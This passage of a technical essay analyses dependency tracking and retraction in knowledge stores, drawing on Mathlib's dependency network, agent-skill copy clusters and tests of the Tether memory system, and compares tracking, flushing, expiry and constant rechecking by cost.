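The most important difference, shown in the second column, is how reasons are recorded. In a deductive database or in Lean, a program carries out or checks every derivation, so no reason can go missing. In the other stores, a writer reaches a conclusion and then reports what it was based on. Doyle's module can work either way. The rules in Stallman and Sussman's circuit program attached their own justifications, but an engineer has to remember to cite the unit of sensor 7.

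Lean's mathematics library gives an idea of how many dependencies writers would leave out. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted 8.4 million dependencies among 308,129 definitions, theorems and other declarations. Lean had inserted 74.2 percent of these dependencies itself, and they do not appear in the source text. For example, when an author writes *a* + 0 = *a*, Lean adds references to the declarations that define "+" and "0" for that kind of number.

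If the library had recorded only the dependencies visible in what its authors wrote, it would have captured about 26 percent of the dependency edges. That figure exaggerates the danger, since many of the hidden edges lead to basic machinery that nobody expects to withdraw. But such expectations can be wrong, as they were when the maintenance team had to withdraw the unit of sensor 7.

### An illustrative budget

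In a hypothetical store of 10,000 entries, with figures invented for illustration, rechecking an entry takes 1 unit of work and recording its edges takes 0.05. Recording the edges of the whole store takes 500 units, once.

With dependency edges recorded, retracting an entry with 200 dependents takes 200 rechecks. Without them, the team would have to recheck all 10,000 entries, so tracking saves 9,800 rechecks at the first retraction, which is more than the work of recording the edges. If the entry has 6,000 dependents, tracking saves only 4,000 rechecks. At 9,500 dependents, a single retraction saves 500 rechecks, which only equals the work of recording the edges.

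A store can also have too few retractions to justify tracking. If the team expects at most one, tracking is worth its 500 units only if the chance of that retraction is above 5 percent for an entry with 200 dependents, or above 12.5 percent for an entry with 6,000.

The figure of 0.05 for tracking depends on how many tokens a recheck takes. In the tests of Tether, writing the edges took roughly 700,000 extra tokens for about 3,200 object versions, or a little over 200 tokens each, according to Wang and colleagues' totals. That amount would be 0.05 of a recheck if a recheck took about 4,400 tokens. A security scan might take that many, but looking up one number would not. The edges need little storage, at about 80 bytes each.

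Rechecking may also be only the start of the work, because an entry that fails has to be rewritten or dropped. In their experiments with MemoRepair, Zhao and colleagues found that beyond the setting they chose, each additional unit of repair work restored only a quarter to a seventh as many entries as before.

### Most entries have few dependents

Whether 200 or 6,000 is more realistic depends on how unevenly people reuse entries. In Mathlib, the median declaration has one direct citation and the mean is 27. The most cited declaration, which Lean uses to interpret numerals, has 89,936 direct citations, while 38.8 percent of declarations have none.

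Counting direct citations understates how many declarations depend on a given one. A declaration used to build categories, the basic objects of one branch of algebra, is not among the 20 most cited, but a group of 59,724 declarations, about a fifth of the library, depends on it through chains of other declarations.

Agent skills show a similar imbalance. A skill is a file of instructions, often with code, that a developer adds to an AI agent to give it a new ability. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 137,470 public skills for copies and adaptations. They found no related skills for 45,678 of them, while the largest cluster of related skills had 61,651 members. These figures count copies rather than dependents, but they also suggest that the worst case is hard to estimate from a typical entry.

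In a store like this, a few retractions account for most of the rechecks. Suppose that 95 of 100 retracted entries have 20 dependents each and the other five have 6,000 each. Retracting all 100 requires 31,900 rechecks, and those five entries account for 94 percent of them.

It therefore makes sense to check widely used premises more carefully before accepting them. If a premise with 6,000 dependents has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the expected work of retracting it later is 60 units. A second check that takes 1 unit of work and catches half of such errors saves 30 units on average. For a premise with 20 dependents, the same check would save only 0.1 units.

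Standard measures of network robustness can hide this risk, because a node can stay connected to the rest of the network after losing a reason it needs. When Li and colleagues removed the declaration that everything equals itself from the Mathlib network, only six other declarations became disconnected from the main body. But 69,580 declarations cite it, and their proofs would all fail without it.

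### What missing edges do to the budget

The budget so far assumes that the writer records every edge. If an error has to travel along four edges to reach a conclusion, and the writer omits each edge independently, the system reaches that conclusion with probability *r*⁴, where *r* is the edge recall. The table uses a recall of 0.95 and the two lower recalls measured for Tether, 0.84 and 0.66.

| Edge recall | One chain of four steps | Two separate chains, either one enough to reach the conclusion | Two separate chains, both needed |
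|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 81% | 97% | 66% |
| 0.84 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.66 | 19% | 34% | 4% |

Parallel paths help in a store that requires every listed reason to hold, as Tether does. A conclusion that depends on the error through two paths will fail if the system can follow either one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *r*⁴)². The benefit is smaller if the paths share an edge, because losing that edge breaks both.

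Keeping alternative supports prevents over-retraction, but each parallel path adds edges that, if missing, can leave a false entry in the store. Suppose two arguments for F both rest on A, each through four steps, and a writer failed to record one edge in the second. When the team withdraws A, the first argument fails, but the second still appears sound, so F stays. The system withdraws F only if all eight edges are on record, which has probability *r*⁸.

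In practice, omissions cluster rather than occurring independently. The tests of Tether showed that a writer misses edges whose facts lie outside its window, so the losses concentrate in certain conversations and leave other chains whole. When some dependencies arrived in a separate session, overall edge recall was 84 percent, and 370 of the 451 affected objects (82 percent) still had every edge in their chain, even though some chains had several steps. Clustering therefore makes a single chain more likely to be complete than the formula suggests, but it also makes a second path less useful, because whatever hid the first path's edges may also hide the second's.

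Missing edges make tracking look more efficient than it is. If all 200 dependents in the budget are four steps from the bad entry and edge recall is 0.84, the system finds about 100 of them, uses 100 units to recheck those, and leaves the other 100 in use. With the 500 units for recording included, a full recheck would be better if each missed entry did more than about 94 units of damage. That threshold is about 250 units at a recall of 0.95 and 58 at 0.66.

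### Two supports from one source

Recording each conclusion's reasons better would still leave some dependencies hidden. Suppose a contractor who never visited the plant also reports that V is cracked, having reworded the inspector's report without citing it. F now has two reasons that look independent. If the inspector withdraws the original report because it concerned another valve, Doyle's module and de Kleer's system will both follow the recorded reasons correctly and keep F because of the contractor's copy.

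A small amount of copying can remove much of the protection that a second report seems to give. If each report has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and they are independent, both are wrong 0.25 percent of the time. If there is a 20 percent chance that one is a copy of the other, the figure is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1.2%,

which is almost five times as high.

Copying is much more common than that among agent skills. Zhu and colleagues detected a relative for 66.8 percent of the skills they analyzed, and 95.3 percent of the related pairs had different authors. Different names on two entries are therefore weak evidence that the entries are independent. Skill registries don't record which skills were derived from which. In one case, an author took a skill for testing website security, moved all 26 of its code blocks into separate files, and replaced much of the text with links. Comparing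 the code in the two skill files would have found nothing in common, but the new version still named the original author.

This matters when someone discovers a bad skill. In January 2026, for example, attackers introduced more than 1,200 malicious skills into OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills with security-relevant code patterns and used their map of copies to find 6,376 related skills. Of these, 2,676 contained the same pattern as the skill that led to them. The other 3,700 might have been harmless, but a reviewer would have had reason to look at them.

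A similarity search can therefore suggest edges that nobody recorded, but it can't establish them. On a test set in which half the pairs were true copies, 95 percent of the matches were correct. But the full collection has about 9.4 billion possible pairs, nearly all of them unrelated, so even a tiny error rate could produce many false matches. A few false matches could join separate families, because a cluster includes any skills connected by a chain of matches. This may partly explain the cluster of 61,651.

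Some common sources can't be detected by looking for similar wording. Two inspectors may have learned the same wrong test from one manual, or the same language model may have misread two different reports in the same way. The most useful second support for F is one that could not be wrong for the same reason, such as a new photograph of the valve.

### Citing a whole entry for one line

An edge shows that one entry depends on another, but usually not on which part. Mathlib's file imports have this problem. A Lean file can import another only as a whole, and Li and colleagues found that the median import uses 1.6 percent of the declarations it brings in. If a store recorded dependencies only between files, and every declaration was equally likely to change, about 98 of every 100 alarms for such an import would be false. Lean can do better because it also records dependencies between individual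 declarations.

A shared store of written notes has no such second record. Suppose the valve team keeps A, B and C on one page, "Sensor 7 and valve V", and the engineer cites the whole page for E. Someone else cites the same page for a spare parts order that uses only the valve's rating. When the team corrects the sensor's unit, the system flags both E and the order, although the order is fine.

Separate entries would avoid the false alarm, but they would give the engineer three things to cite. If the engineer remembers each with a probability of 95 percent, the chance of citing all three is 86 percent. The coarse citation would have linked E to the unit even if the engineer never thought about units. Making entries smaller therefore reduces over-retraction but makes under-retraction more likely. A team could keep a premise in the same entry as the conventions needed to read it, such as a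 sensor reading with its unit, and put facts that people use for different purposes in separate entries.

It also matters how a conclusion uses the entry it cites. In Mathlib, 43.9 percent of dependencies occur only in a proof, 8.1 percent only in the statement of a theorem or definition, and 48 percent in both. If a theorem used only in a proof becomes unavailable, the claim keeps its meaning and someone may find another proof, but changing a definition used in the statement changes the claim itself. Similarly, E uses the sensor reading as evidence, while its meaning depends on the definition of "overpressured". A store that recorded the kind of dependency could flag E as needing new evidence if the reading were retracted, or as needing reinterpretation if the definition changed. But the writer would have to make that distinction, because a program given only the citation can't.

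### Four policies

A team that doesn't want to track dependencies has simpler options. It can recheck every entry before each use. It can flush the store after any failure, leaving every earlier entry unsettled. Or it can let entries expire at a certain age.

Suppose a premise with 200 dependents fails every 100 days in the store of 10,000 entries. In each 100-day period, readers use 3,000 different entries, each five times at regular intervals. Entries expire after 50 days under the age rule. Readers use the 200 dependents no more often than other entries.

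| Policy | Rechecks in 100 days | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Track dependencies | 60 | nearly complete edges, expensive checks, few dependents per failure |
| Flush on any failure | 3,000 | rare failures that people notice, incomplete edges |
| Expire by age | up to 6,000 | facts that change at a fairly predictable rate, failures that nobody reports |
| Recheck before every use | 15,000 | cheap checks, or mistakes too serious to risk |

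The 60 rechecks do not include the 500 units for recording the edges. Tracking makes up for those units at the first failure when compared with any of the alternatives. But if readers used only ten different entries between failures, a flush would require 10 rechecks, and tracking would avoid 9.8 of them on average. Tracking would then need about 51 failures to make up for the 500 units, so a flush is better for a store that is rarely read.

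The flush requires more rechecks as failures become more frequent. With a failure every ten days, readers in the example would never return to an entry before the next flush, so the flush would require 15,000 rechecks, as many as checking before every use. Expiry would still require at most 6,000, and tracking about 300.

A flush also discards good work. Lin and colleagues give an example with two projects and a release that needs both. One project may be finished, and the other may have a valid audit receipt, each with a probability of one half. A mistake about either project counts as a loss of 1/4, and a mistake about the release as 1/2. If the receipt later becomes invalid, keeping the old plan has an expected loss of 1/4. Resetting both projects still has an expected loss of 1/8, because half the time the team repeats finished work. Correcting only the receipt reduces the loss to zero.

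Neither tracking nor flushing starts until someone records a failure. Wang and colleagues also tried a flush in the replay of real software advisories. The assistant wrongly published 1.2 percent of the downstream objects when the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, but 27.5 percent when the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, because the writing model had often missed the failure.

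Flushing only part of the store does not replace knowing which beliefs depend on which. Wang and colleagues tested a version that withdrew verdicts only on objects that shared a recorded fact with the failed one. On their main benchmark, the assistant published 1.4 percent of the objects one step from the failure, but 46 to 57 percent of those further away.

Expiry and constant rechecking don't need a report of a failure, but they do need a check against a source outside the store. An engineer who rechecks E by comparing 520 with 400 again will make the same mistake, however often the entry expires. In the tests of Tether, the verification tool always returned the current truth. A store of definitions and findings seldom has such a tool, so checking A would mean reading the data sheet for sensor 7.

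Age is also a poor guide to whether some entries need checking. A yearly check is reasonable for B, the valve's rating, because it could change whenever the plant replaces the valve. But C, the reading of 520 on 3 May, will never become outdated, and A was wrong from the start.

The choice also depends on how long checks take. Wang and colleagues estimate from the number of calls, not from measured times, that an assistant that checks everything takes 3 percent longer per request than one with Tether if checks are instantaneous, and 25 percent longer if a check takes as long as a call to the language model. When checks are that fast, a team with unreliable edges loses little by checking everything. Tracking saves much more time when a check means sending someone to inspect a valve.

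A team can also use different policies for different entries. It could let premises about equipment expire every year and track everything derived from them, so a routine check leads to further work only when a premise has changed. Before an irreversible step such as scrapping V, it could inspect the valve again regardless of what the store contains, since an inspection costs much less than a new valve.
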